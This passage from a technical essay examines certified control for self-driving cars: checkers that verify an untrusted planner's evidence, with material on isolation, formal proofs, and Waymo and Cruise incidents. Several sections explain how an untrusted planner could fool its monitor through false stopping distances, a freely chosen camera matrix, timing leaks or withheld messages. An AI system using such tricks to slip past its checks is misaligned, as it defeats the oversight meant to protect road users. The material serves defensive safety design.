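Genuine and recent readings are not enough if the planner can set the conditions they are checked against. The published LiDAR certificate lets the planner supply values such as the stopping distance and the lane edge. A false value for either is as dangerous as an oversized gap between points.

In the earlier example, a person is 5 metres ahead and the true stopping distance is 10 metres. If the planner gives a stopping distance of 4 metres, echoes from the person pass the distance test and the checker counts them as evidence that the road is clear. If the planner gives the correct distance but moves the right edge of the lane from 1.5 metres right of centre to 0.5 metres left of it, the person is outside the rectangle and the certificate passes.

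The planner can safely supply a value if no false value could make an unsafe action pass. Row heights meet this condition, provided the checker confirms that each height has a row of points close to it. The other values need a different source:

| Value | Where it should come from |
|---|---|
| Stopping distance | The checker computes it from a trusted speed measurement, a fixed reaction time and a fixed deceleration. |
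| Edges of the rectangle | The checker computes the strip that the car will cover from the proposed trajectory and the car's dimensions. |
| Permitted gaps between points | Engineers fix them at design time, possibly with smaller gaps at higher speeds. |
| Velocities of other objects | The sensor measures and signs them, or the checker derives them from signed readings. |
| Camera calibration | The checker stores it and allows only small corrections. |
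| Brightness thresholds for lane markings | Engineers fix them or limit them to a narrow range. |

In Guajardo and colleagues' design, the monitor calculates the stopping distance itself, but it uses a velocity that the planner states for each object. The monitor compares this with the velocity in each LiDAR reading, which catches a false value only if the scanner measures and signs that velocity. An ordinary LiDAR unit measures distance, and a Doppler unit adds only the speed along the beam. If the planner's software supplies what the scanner doesn't measure, it could report a stationary lorry as moving away at 15 m/s. For a car at 20 m/s, with both vehicles braking at 7.5 m/s², the required gap would then drop from 26.7 metres to 11.7.

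The camera certificate has a less obvious weakness of this kind. The planner supplies two lane lines as seen from above and a matrix that converts this view to the camera's. The monitor checks that the lines are parallel and the right distance apart, then uses the matrix to project them onto the image and looks for matching marks. But a matrix of this type can map the corners of any quadrilateral to the corners of any other. If the planner can choose the matrix freely, it can project correctly spaced parallel lines onto almost any two straight bright lines in the image, such as the top and bottom of a concrete barrier, so the test for parallel lines and correct spacing no longer constrains anything.

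Jackson and colleagues originally used a fixed matrix, but it worked poorly on bends and with different camera angles, so they switched to one supplied by the planner. The change made the monitor more tolerant, but it also moved camera calibration from the checker to the planner, which the checker is not supposed to trust.

### Isolation from the planner

Checking certificates is pointless if the planner can change the checker's memory or send its own commands to the actuators. In the camera prototype, the camera, planner, monitor and actuators each run in a separate container, an environment in which a program sees only its own files and processes. Each permitted connection has its own virtual network. Jackson and colleagues considered stronger separation, such as virtual machines or separate hardware, but chose containers for speed and portability.

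The containers all use the same Linux kernel, so a flaw in the kernel could give the planner access to the checker. *High-Fidelity Specification of Real-World Devices* (Murphy, Rizaldi and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that device drivers caused most of the vulnerabilities recorded for Linux from 2018 to 2022. A self-driving car needs device drivers for every camera, scanner and network connection.

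A verified kernel would remove much of this risk. *Making the Software TCB Trustworthy* (2019), a presentation on seL4, lists proofs that the kernel's code follows its specification, that the specification enforces isolation, and that the compiled program preserves the meaning of the code. At the time, the proofs did not cover the kernel's startup, used a simplified model of the memory hardware and caches, and did not rule out timing leaks. If the checker uses a shared secret key, a timing leak might let the planner infer it.

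*Minimizing Trust with Exclusively-Used Physically-Isolated Hardware* (2022) argues that trust in shared machines is often misplaced, because attackers have exploited flaws in processors, memory, attached devices and system software. Putting the checker on its own small computer avoids most of these problems. But if the planner's computer is on the same network as the steering and brakes, the actuators must reject commands that did not come from the checker. The checker must also forward the exact action it approved, because if it only sends "continue", the planner could get approval for one trajectory and then send another.

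The actuators also need a timer. In the camera prototype, the monitor triggers a stop if the planner stops sending output, but it cannot do so if the monitor itself has crashed. Each approval should therefore expire after a short time, so that the car starts its fallback if no new approval arrives.

### The proof of the LiDAR checker

Jackson and colleagues verified the 32-line LiDAR checker with a Hoare-style proof, which attaches statements to points in the program and shows that each statement is true whenever execution reaches its point. A loop's statement must be true before the first iteration and remain true after each one. For the LiDAR checker, the statement is roughly that the variable "result" is true exactly when all the rows examined so far have passed. After the last row, this statement covers the whole certificate. They prove that each loop ends by noting that the number of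 items left to examine falls with every iteration.

They wrote this proof by hand, and no proof assistant has checked it. It also leaves out several things:

- **Data types.** Python does not check that a "number" in the certificate really is a number. A planner could conceivably send an object for which every comparison comes out true. Signatures would prevent this for the points but not for unsigned values such as row heights. Jackson and colleagues expect a real system to use a stricter language, such as SPARK Ada or a safe subset of C.
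- **Crashes.** The program divides by each point's forward distance, so a point exactly level with the scanner stops it with an error. An empty row does the same. A crash approves nothing, but it is only safe if earlier approvals expire.
- **The code that ran.** The proof covers a slight variant of the program on the car. The printed version contains symbols such as "&&" and "++" that Python does not accept in this form, so it could not run without changes.
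- **Everything below the source code.** The proof takes the Python interpreter, the arithmetic and the processor as given.

The verified program also accepts the certificate without points, because the specification does.

### From equations to machine code

*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) closed most of the gaps between source code and processor for a simpler monitor. The example is a robot with top speed V driving towards an obstacle at distance d. The robot's controller runs at least once every ε seconds. The robot may drive at any speed up to V if d ≥ εV, and otherwise it must stop. Their robot had a top speed of 25 cm/s and a cycle of 0.22 seconds, so it had to stop if the obstacle was less than 5.5 centimetres away.

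The engineer first proves in KeYmaera X that a robot following this rule never hits the obstacle. The proof covers the rule and a differential equation that describes the robot's motion. The software then derives a monitor from the proof. The monitor tests each proposed speed and replaces it with a stop if the test fails. It also checks whether the measured motion still fits the equation.

The proof uses exact real numbers, which a processor cannot store. The software therefore replaces each number with a range between two 32-bit integers. If two ranges overlap, a comparison between them may have no definite answer, in which case the monitor treats the proposed speed as unsafe. CakeML, a compiler with its own correctness proof, translates the monitor into machine code. Machine-checked proofs show that each step preserves the safety result.

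The trusted base is still substantial. It includes the cores of two proof assistants (about 12,000 lines), definitions that the team translated by hand between the two assistants, a parser, and the software that solves arithmetic problems. Bohrer and colleagues also assume that the untrusted controller cannot alter the monitor's memory, and that the drivers for the sensor, clock and motors work correctly.

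In tests, a faulty controller accelerated the robot near the obstacle, but the monitor intervened and the robot stopped a few centimetres short. The formal model assumes that the robot's laser sensor always returns the true distance, but the sensor detected only about 94% of obstacles. For the other 6%, the proof guarantees only that the monitor responds correctly to the reading it receives, even though that reading is wrong. According to the project page *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, follow-up work made the method more robust and extended it to a wider range of models.

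### Thirteen bugs in a proof checker

VeriPhy's monitor works with a few numbers, such as a distance and a speed. A checker for traffic would have to process long, structured certificates, and a recent case from Linux shows what can go wrong. Linux lets users load small programs, called eBPF programs, into its kernel after an automatic analysis finds them safe. Because the analysis is crude and rejects some safe programs, researchers built an extension that accepts a proof from the user when the analysis fails, much as in Necula's proof-carrying code. About 5,000 lines of unverified C code check the proof.

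Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, tried to formalise this checker and found 13 bugs. One was in a rule for comparing products, which is valid for ordinary integers but not for the fixed-width numbers in a processor. In 8-bit arithmetic, 64 × 2 gives −128. They used this rule to build a 13-step certificate that the checker accepted as proof of any claim.

Another bug made the checker accept certain steps without examining them. Valid certificates used these steps regularly, and in one set of real programs they made up 7.2% of all steps. Testing with valid certificates would never have revealed the problem, because a correct checker accepts them too. Tests of a driving checker likewise need certificates that are wrong in many different ways, not just a few altered versions of valid ones.

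Keel is a verified replacement for the existing checker, with about 6,600 lines of C. Its proofs establish that it accepts only valid certificates, makes no memory errors, and needs time and memory at most proportional to its input size. The proof connecting the C code to the specification has 52,398 lines, and the proof of the time and memory limits has another 12,863. Cai and colleagues used Claude Code and Gemini 4 Argon to help develop the proofs, but they do not have to trust these AI tools because the proof assistant Lean checks every step. In the kernel, Keel was 1.3 times as fast overall as the checker it replaces.

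Two of Keel's features would be useful in a car. First, the kernel produces the claim the certificate must prove, and Keel checks that the certificate is for that claim. A driving checker that computes its own stopping distance does the same. Second, Keel's limit on running time would stop a planner from keeping the checker busy with a million points while the car drives on. Keel still relies on the kernel to produce the right claim, several formal specifications, a 268-line program that prints the C code, and an ordinary C compiler.

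### How independent the checker is

A monitor that engineers call independent, because a separate team wrote it or because it runs on its own computer, may still fail at the same times as the planner. In an invented example, a planner misses one obstacle in 1,000, and so does a monitor with its own perception. If the failures were independent, both would miss one obstacle in a million. But if the monitor misses 10% of the obstacles that the planner misses, perhaps because some are hard for any system to see, both will miss one in 10,000. Jackson and colleagues note that a second implementation adds "less confidence than is often assumed".

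Certified control depends less on this kind of diversity. If the assumptions of its safety argument are true, the checker catches every planner error the argument covers, including errors a second perception system would share. But if an assumption is false, the planner and checker can easily fail together.

The planner and the checker use the same sensors, so when a false reading misleads the planner, the checker accepts it as valid evidence. If the checker takes the lane position from the planner's map, both will be wrong where roadworks have moved the lane. Training data can also lead both to make the same error. The LiDAR checker has no learned parts, but engineers might choose its permitted gaps using the recordings that trained the planner. If those recordings contain no fallen cables, nothing in them will show that the gaps are too wide. The same engineers may also have assumed dry-road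 braking in both programs.

Giving the checker its own sensor would remove one of these links. Jackson and colleagues suggest that the planner could then send only directions for where to look in the checker's own LiDAR data. The checker would need no snow filter, and a fault in the planner's scanner could not produce false evidence. Two scanners of the same model could still misread the same glass wall, so a different type of sensor, such as radar, would give better protection. But radar usually has a coarser resolution and may be unable to confirm that a 90-centimetre gap is empty. If the checker required both sensors to support every action, it would also refuse whenever either one provided too little evidence.

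## Evidence about lanes, signals and the meaning of a scene

A laser return is direct evidence of clear space, but no sensor reading can show as directly that a white stripe marks the edge of a lane. The stripe's meaning is a convention, and a road authority can move the lane by repainting it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, reflects this in a letter to Waymo, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). The letter defines traffic control devices by their purpose, communicating a message to road users, and includes the signs and signals on school buses.

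Object categories raise a different problem. The LiDAR checker cannot tell a paper bag from a rock. The two differ physically, but the danger comes from weight, which neither LiDAR nor a camera measures.

| Claim | What sensor readings can support | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The lane is clear. | Laser pulses crossed it without hitting anything. | Obstacles small enough to fit between the pulses |
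| These stripes bound the lane. | Two thin, bright stripes run a lane's width apart. | Whether the markings are still in force, and which way traffic runs between them |
| The object is a paper bag. | Its size, shape and colour | Its weight |
| The light is green. | A green lamp is lit at a certain place. | Which lane the lamp controls |
| The officer is waving the car through. | A person's arm is moving. | Whether the person is an officer, and which driver the gesture is for |
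| The bus is loading children. | Red lamps are flashing and a stop arm is out. | Whether local law requires this car to stop |

The car needs evidence of what something is only when that classification would permit an action that the checker would otherwise refuse. If the car brakes for both bags and rocks, the certificate doesn't have to show which one is ahead, but if the planner proposes driving over a bag, the certificate has to show that the object is harmless.

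### Two tests for lane lines

Jackson and colleagues designed a certificate to confirm that the planner has located the lane lines correctly. It contains:

- a signed camera image
- the left and right lane lines as seen from above, each described by a quadratic curve
- a matrix that converts the view from above into the camera's view
- brightness thresholds for picking out the markings

The geometric test checks that the two curves are parallel, with a roughly constant distance between them, and that the average distance is close to the expected lane width, which is 12 feet (3.66 metres) on a US motorway. At points along the left curve, the checker measures the distance to the right curve at right angles to the left one. Measuring straight across the picture would make the lane seem too wide on bends. Where the lane runs at 20 degrees to the car's heading, a 3.66-metre lane would measure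 3.9 metres across.

A planner could pass this test with two well-spaced curves that have nothing to do with the road, so the conformance test compares the curves with the image. The checker first keeps only pixels that are very bright or lie on a sharp change in brightness. It then projects each curve onto the image and turns it into a template, with positive values along the curve and negative values on either side. A thin stripe under the curve scores well, but a broad patch of sunlight scores badly because it also covers the negative values. The checker blurs the template slightly to allow for small errors and gives more weight to the part of the curve nearest the car.

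The checker slides the left template across the left side of the image and the right template across the right side. The best match must lie where the planner placed the line, and its score must exceed a fixed threshold. If the planner placed the left line well to the right of the real marking, the best match lies to the left of the planner's line, and the certificate fails.

A certificate that passes both tests shows only that the image contains two thin stripes in plausible positions. At roadworks, the old markings may still be visible beside the temporary ones, and either pair could pass. A car on the wrong side of a two-way road also has lines to its left and right that could pass. A planner that leaves out LiDAR evidence only weakens its certificate, but with lane markings it can choose one pair of stripes, ignore the sign that closes the lane between them, and still pass.

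### The openpilot trial

Jackson and colleagues tested the checker on recorded drives from Comma2k19, a public dataset, with lane lines detected by openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The recordings included roads other than motorways and a rainy night. The checker caught several detection failures. In each case openpilot corrected itself within a few seconds, though a car travelling at 20 m/s covers 60 metres in three seconds. Some of the wrong lines looked acceptable in the camera image, where parallel lines converge anyway, but were clearly implausible when viewed from above.

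Each certificate took up about 45 kilobytes, mostly for the image, and each check took about 0.18 seconds on a laptop. A camera that delivers 20 images a second would leave 0.05 seconds per check. Jackson and colleagues accept that the checks are too slow for a production car but expect optimisation to make them fast enough.

The paper reports no error rates, only that the checker was right "in most cases" and that the experiments were not exhaustive. This is little evidence of whether the checker is usable, because at 20 images a second, even a checker that is right about 99% of images would make an error every five seconds on average. On the model car, the researchers stuck extra tape to the floor to mislead a simple lane detector, and the checker rejected the resulting lines every time, but the paper does not give the number of attempts.

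The camera checks, including the one that uses LiDAR, total 325 lines of code, compared with 1,072 for the simple lane detector. The gap is much larger for Openpilot's detector, which is a neural network with around 33 layers. The group has not formally verified the camera checks. A proof could show that the code computes the match score correctly, but there is no counterpart to the line segment lemma to show that a high score implies a real lane. Jackson and colleagues call this certificate "inherently less trustworthy" than the LiDAR one, because following lane lines is a social convention.

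Two kinds of scene caused false refusals. At traffic lights, queues of cars hid the lane lines, which could also happen on a motorway when a car ahead changes lanes. In another recording, the right-hand line was so faded that its score fell below the threshold. The checker might have avoided this if the planner had adapted the brightness thresholds to the scene, as it is designed to do, but the group used constants because they could not find suitable values in the openpilot recordings.

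### Adding LiDAR to the camera image

Some cars, notably Teslas, have swerved towards concrete barriers, apparently because the software mistook a band of sunlight for a lane line. Jackson and colleagues took one such image from an online video and confirmed that the inferred lines would fail the geometric test. But a band of light at a different angle might pass both tests, even though its position on the barrier, above the road, shows that it isn't a lane line.

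The combined certificate therefore adds LiDAR points that lie on the claimed lane lines. The checker confirms that the points match the lines and are close to the ground plane, a flat surface that represents the road. To test this, the group laid one strip of tape on the floor and another on a raised platform, so that the two looked like an ordinary lane from the camera's position. The checker rejected the certificate because the points on the raised strip were too high.

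This works because a second sensor could measure a physical consequence of the false claim. A streak of sunlight on the road, a line of tar or an old marking would still pass because each is on the ground.

The planner finds the ground plane with RANSAC, a standard method that fits planes to small random samples of LiDAR points and keeps the plane that the most points support. RANSAC works poorly on steep or very uneven roads. The certificate contains no evidence that the plane is right, so Jackson and colleagues count the software that finds it as part of the trusted base. If the false line is 0.8 metres up a barrier and 3.66 metres from the real line, a plane tilted by 12 degrees passes through both, and the certificate is accepted.

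Moving RANSAC into the checker would make it hard to verify, and the checker receives only the points in the certificate. Jackson and colleagues hope that the planner can instead supply some low-lying points to justify the plane. The checker could also limit the plane's tilt. With a limit of 3 degrees relative to the true road surface, a false line at that distance could be at most 19 centimetres above the road, which rules out the barrier but not the top of a kerb.

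### Is the light green?

The lane-line design by Jackson and colleagues suggests a certificate for traffic lights, though they did not build one. They mention techniques for finding the parts of an image that influenced a network's output, and suggest that a planner could submit those parts as evidence. For a traffic light, the planner could send a signed image and mark the pixels that show the lit lamp. Checking that the marked pixels are green would take only a few lines of code.

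But green pixels could also come from a shop sign, or from the light for the next lane. The checker would need a map that gives each lamp's position and the lane it controls, plus the car's position and heading, to work out where the correct lamp should appear in the image. Suppose two lamps hang 3 metres apart and the measured heading is wrong by one degree. At 60 metres, the error shifts the expected position by about 1 metre, and the correct lamp is still the closest to it. At 100 metres, the shift is 1.75 metres, and the checker picks the wrong lamp.

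A second sensor would help less than it did with the barrier. A second camera can reveal glare or a fault in the first one, and LiDAR can confirm that the traffic light's housing is at its mapped position, but neither shows which lane the lamp controls. The map does, but only as of the last survey. A signature on the map shows who issued it, but not whether workers have since moved the light.

The traffic light could also transmit its state in a signed message, for example that signal group 4 is green for the next six seconds. The checker could verify the signature and the time with simple code, without an image. It would still need the map to connect group 4 with the car's lane, and it would have to assume that the lamps display what the controller transmits. If a wiring fault shows green to the crossing traffic as well, both streams may enter the junction. A police officer who overrides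 the lights sends no message.

Because evidence reaches the checker through the planner, a planner that fails to pass on a message is more dangerous when the message withdraws permission than when it grants it. Failing to pass on a "green" message only keeps the planner's own car from moving. But if a school bus transmitted "stop arm extended" and the planner failed to pass this on, the checker could let the car drive past the bus. The checker would have to receive such messages directly, and even then it could not treat silence as permission, because the bus's transmitter might be broken.

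### Waymo and the school buses

In Atlanta on 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car came out of a side street towards a school bus that had stopped with its red lights flashing. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students getting off, and past the extended stop arm.

In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles because cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus sometimes drove on. The software had classified the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved it to make room. The recall report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), traces this to an August software release that changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions, and had updated all the vehicles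 by 17 November.

A certificate about obstacles would probably not have prevented this. The recall report states that the sensors for detecting and avoiding people remained fully functional while the cars passed the buses. The cars hit nothing, so the space ahead of them was presumably clear. A certificate that allowed for children hidden behind the bus would have limited a car's speed, but might still have let the car creep past. Evidence about lane lines is irrelevant here.

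Catching the error would have required a rule about buses. For example, once the planner reports a school bus with active signals, the checker could record this and refuse all forward movement until it receives evidence that the bus has finished loading. In the cases in the recall report, the car was already yielding to the bus, so the planner had the information needed to trigger the rule. The August release would not have affected the rule, because the checker would not use the planner's predictions. An ordinary run-time monitor could enforce the same rule without certificates, but a certificate matters when the car has to show that it may move again.

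Images are poor evidence that a bus's lamps are not flashing. Flashing lamps are dark between flashes, so the planner would have to send a continuous series of images. At 20 images a second and 45 kilobytes each, two seconds of video would take up 1.8 megabytes. The checker would also have to verify that the marked pixels show the lamps and not a dark part of the bodywork, which would put bus recognition back in the trusted base.

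Requiring evidence that the bus has driven off would be stricter and simpler. LiDAR can detect the bus's movement, and a bus that is driving away is not loading children. The car would sometimes wait longer than the law requires, and it could wait indefinitely if the bus was parked or if the car was blocking it. Waymo designs its software to avoid this kind of obstruction.

A later case in Austin, Texas, had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus with flashing lights and two extended stop arms. The car sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

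If the checker accepted a remote agent's signed answer as evidence, this certificate would have passed, because the agent really had signed the answer, even though it was wrong. Under the stricter rule, that answer would not have been enough, and the car would have stayed where it was. But the rule must also apply when the planner only suspects a school bus. If the planner never reports one, the rule never takes effect, and to prove that no vehicle in view is a school bus, the checker would have to classify every one.

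Incidents continued after the recall. By late January 2026, the Austin school district had recorded 23 and Atlanta's schools nine (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the software update was adequate. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said that the update was complete (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the later incidents, so it is unclear how many of them a rule triggered by the planner's own report would have prevented.

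Waymo also maintains that its cars do better around school buses than human drivers do. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's chief safety officer cites more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers in Austin. Five other vehicles passed the bus on 12 January. These figures do not show which group has the lower violation rate, because they do not include how often each group encountered a stopped bus.

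Two other Waymo recalls show the same difference between failing to recognise a hazard and failing to respond to it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars on faster roads that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane and slowed down, but did not always stop. A fixed rule could have caught this, because the planner had already identified the danger. In another recall, NHTSA warned that Waymo cars could enter closed construction zones on motorways and continue at speed. The planned remedy included teaching the software to detect such zones, so a rule that relied on the planner's detections would probably have failed too. The cars might also have passed a LiDAR certificate check, because a lane closed by a few cones can be physically clear.

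### Exposing weak evidence

Jackson and colleagues answer the complaint that their checker rejects lanes with faded lines by arguing that certified control does not create or worsen the problem "but merely exposes it". A car that follows a barely visible line is relying on weak evidence with or without a checker. A designer who accepts that risk can lower the checker's threshold, and safe self-driving cars may need better road markings.

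This is a good reply when the certificate contains all the evidence that the planner has, but in the prototype it doesn't. A driver in a queue at a traffic light knows where the lane is because the lines were visible a few seconds earlier. The checker judges each image separately, so it rejects the certificate even if the planner has stored the lines' positions. Jackson and colleagues list combining evidence from several images as future work. Their example of a faded line is also ambiguous, because the fixed brightness thresholds may have contributed to the failure.

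Lowering the threshold can also let in false lines, because the same threshold applies to every scene. In an invented example, a fresh line scores 0.8, a faded one 0.4 and a band of sunlight on a barrier 0.5. Any threshold low enough to accept the faded line also accepts the sunlight, so the designer depends on the other tests to reject it. A refusal can also be dangerous if it makes the car stop in traffic.

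The reply is more convincing for the school buses. In a December 2025 letter, NHTSA asked Waymo what criteria the software or a remote agent uses to decide that a car may proceed despite a stopped school bus. It also asked for video of each incident alongside the car's planned path and its predictions for other road users. If a checker had required evidence for those criteria, Waymo's engineers would have had to settle them before the cars went into service.

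## When the checker refuses an action

A checker can refuse an action for four reasons, and only one of them is that the action is dangerous:

| Cause | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The action is unsafe. | A person is standing within the stopping distance. | A different action |
| The action is safe, but the planner built a poor certificate. | The planner deleted too many LiDAR points and left a gap wider than the limit. | A better certificate for the same action |
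| The evidence is unavailable. | A queue of cars hides the lane lines, or heavy snow blocks most of the beams. | Another kind of evidence, or a change in conditions |
| The certificate is late. | The planner's computer is overloaded, so the readings are too old when they arrive. | A fresh certificate in the next cycle |

An ordinary monitor can refuse an action because the action is unsafe, because readings are missing or late, or because it misreads the scene. Under certified control, the checker can also refuse because the certificate is poor. Jackson and colleagues think it reasonable to stop the car when a planner bug causes such a refusal, since critical systems routinely halt when an internal check fails, but they concede that this is harder to defend when the intervention is itself risky. Their footnote gives the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, whose guidance system shut down after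 an arithmetic error. It is uncertain whether the flight would have succeeded if the software had ignored the error.

The checker usually can't determine the cause of a refusal. A 1.5-metre gap in a row of LiDAR points could mean that the planner misclassified a person as snow, that it deleted too many points, or that a dark surface returned no echo. The car's response therefore has to be safe in all of these cases. Engineers can later search the recorded scan for a valid certificate, without a time limit. If they find one, the scan contained enough evidence and the planner failed to use it.

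### Choosing a response

Braking hard at once is the simplest response, but it is dangerous when another vehicle is close behind. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s brakes at 7.5 m/s². A driver 15 metres behind, at the same speed, reacts after one second and then brakes equally hard. The driver hits the car at a relative speed of 7.5 m/s, and would have needed a gap of 20 metres to avoid the collision. If the car brakes at only 3 m/s², the gap shrinks by 2.5 metres, but the car needs 66.7 metres to stop instead of 26.7. The recall summary *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024) reports that the robotaxi company Cruise recalled 1,194 driving systems because they might brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind.

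The last accepted fail-safe trajectory is usually a better choice because it does not depend on why the new certificate failed. It becomes dangerous if one of its assumptions has since become false, for example if a collision has left the car unable to steer or brake as the trajectory requires.

While the car follows this trajectory, the planner can submit another proposal. If the branching point is half a second away and the checker runs ten times a second, the planner has about five attempts before the car starts to brake. But each attempt is another chance for the checker to accept an unsafe action. In the earlier example, false distant readings hid a person from the LiDAR checker in about one scan in 190. A planner that kept proposing to drive towards that person would get approval after 19 seconds on average. One approval allows only one cycle of movement, but requiring several in a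 row before a stopped car sets off is safer.

A simpler controller can take over, as in the Simplex architecture. But if it uses the same perception system as the planner, it may steer the car into an obstacle that the planner missed.

Handing over to a person takes time. If a driver needs five seconds to take control, a car at 20 m/s travels 100 metres first. Jackson and colleagues consider even a driver in the car a problematic fallback, because people's attention declines when they monitor a system for long periods. A remote assistant also has to wait for a connection and sees only what the car's sensors transmit. A handover is therefore safe only if the car can keep itself safe until the person responds.

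### Switching to the fallback and back

A safe fallback can still fail if the car switches to it too late. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023) presents a logic for proving that the switching is safe. The logic builds on RSS rules. Each rule pairs a condition P, such as a minimum following distance, with a response α, such as braking. For each rule, engineers prove that if P is true when the car starts α, α causes no collision. A switching module lets the planner drive while P is true and otherwise carries out α.

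The proof does not apply once P is false, so the switch has to happen while P is still true. Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s and needs 26.7 metres to stop. The monitor checks ten times a second, so the car covers 2 metres between checks. If the monitor finds a gap of 27 metres and lets the planner continue, the gap will be 25 metres at the next check, which is too short. The monitor therefore has to start braking whenever the gap is below 28.7 metres, even if the brakes respond instantly.

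Eberhart and colleagues return control to the planner when P is "robustly satisfied", meaning it holds with a margin. Without a margin, a car following a slower vehicle could keep switching between braking and accelerating. A designer might have the car start braking when the gap is within 1 metre of the required distance, and return control to the planner only when the gap is 5 metres above that distance.

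In a system with fail-safe trajectories, the planner could regain control as soon as the checker accepts a new certificate, although waiting until it accepts several makes the ride smoother.

Fallbacks can also have fallbacks. In Eberhart and colleagues' main case study, a car pulls over to a chosen stopping position. The first rule guarantees that it gets there without a collision, provided that the other vehicles keep a constant speed. If one of them changes speed, a second rule interrupts the manoeuvre and keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, but no longer guarantees that the car reaches the stopping position. Their notation for this is

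α →_A β

which means that the car carries out α as long as the assumption A is true, and switches to β if A fails. The proof therefore gives a strong guarantee when A is true throughout and a weaker one when it is not. The first manoeuvre must never bring the car into a state from which the second could not keep it safe. If the car is halfway into the next lane when a vehicle there brakes, for example, it must already have enough distance to stop.

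### One false refusal in a million

A checker that runs ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If it wrongly refuses one certificate in a million, a car will have one false refusal about every 28 hours of driving. According to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Waymo had more than 2,500 vehicles. If a fleet of 2,500 cars drove ten hours a day with this checker, it would have about 900 false refusals a day. The rate would have to fall to about one in 900 million for the fleet to have only one a day.

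Many false refusals would have no visible effect, because at ten checks a second, a car with a half-second margin starts to brake only after about five refusals in a row. If a much worse checker wrongly refused one certificate in a thousand, and its errors were independent, the probability that it would wrongly refuse five particular certificates in a row would be one in 10¹⁵. Five false refusals in a row would then occur about once in three million years.

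But errors usually come in clusters, because a worn lane line can stay worn for a hundred metres and snow can fall for hours. Suppose the same checker's false refusals always come in runs of 30, each caused by three seconds of bad road markings. A run then occurs once every 30,000 checks, and the car brakes unnecessarily every 50 minutes. The average is one refusal per thousand checks in both cases, so it is almost useless for predicting how often the car will brake.

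Jackson and colleagues suggest that a LiDAR checker could tolerate a gap that does not keep recurring in later scans. This would remove many isolated refusals but few long runs of them. Whether a checker is usable depends on how long these runs last and under what conditions they occur, including conditions that affect many cars at once.

### A pullover with a pedestrian under the car

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but ran over her and stopped with her trapped underneath. About a twentieth of a second later it began to pull over, dragging her some 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs this sequence from investigation reports commissioned by Cruise. The reports do not mention certificates, but the crash is relevant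 to any system with a fallback.

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), its software was designed to pull over after some collisions and stay put after others, depending on features such as the location and apparent severity of the impact. The software misclassified this collision as a side impact and chose to pull over. The car was already in the lane next to the kerb, and Koopman notes that a mapping error contributed to the decision to move.

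Remote assistants connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. The car stopped only because the trapped pedestrian caused a wheel to slip, which triggered a degraded driving mode. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

The crash shows that a fallback that moves the vehicle needs its own evidence that the movement is safe. The industry calls the intended end state of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that, despite the name, this only means a stable stop intended to reduce crash risk. Other options may carry less risk. Cruise's choice of fallback also relied on perception that had already lost track of the pedestrian.

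The crash shows that software should not choose between staying and moving after a collision based on an unchecked guess about what the car has hit. Staying in place is not always right either, since another vehicle could hit the car there.

A LiDAR certificate for the road ahead would probably not have helped, because the pedestrian was under the car, where the car's body blocked the LiDAR's view. A cruder rule could have worked, in which the checker refuses all movement after any collision until a person confirms that moving is safe. Cruise's software had detected the collision and only got its type wrong, so this rule would have kept the car stationary. Koopman likewise argues that moving again should at least have required an override from the remote assistance centre. However, under such a rule a car might block a lane for several minutes after a harmless bump. Cruise instead updated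 its collision detection, and reported that with the update the car would have stayed where it was.

Road testing was unlikely to reveal this fault. Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur every 10 to 100 million miles. The investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator describes the crash as the company's first pedestrian injury in over five million miles. At the estimated rate, five million miles of driving would produce 0.05 to 0.5 such collisions on average. Fallbacks are rarely used, and one that is dangerous only after an unusual collision is tested even more rarely, so engineers have to look for such cases deliberately.

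### Waiting for an answer in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage also caused a "concentrated spike" in requests, and the resulting delays added to the congestion. (Waymo's account does not mention certificates either.)

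Some cars stopped in the middle of intersections, and other drivers had to swerve around them (Fortune, 2025). SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that over 1,500 Waymo cars stalled, that someone had to retrieve a car manually in at least 63 cases, and that an ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. The number of stalled cars may be too high as a measure of the fallback's effects, because Waymo told the state regulator in a filing that its total for stoppages during the outage may include stops for congestion and other ordinary traffic conditions.

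Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once every 28 hours, and each answer takes one minute. That is about 36 requests an hour, and two assistants can answer 120. If a power cut makes 800 of the cars ask within a few minutes, the assistants need more than six and a half hours to clear the backlog.

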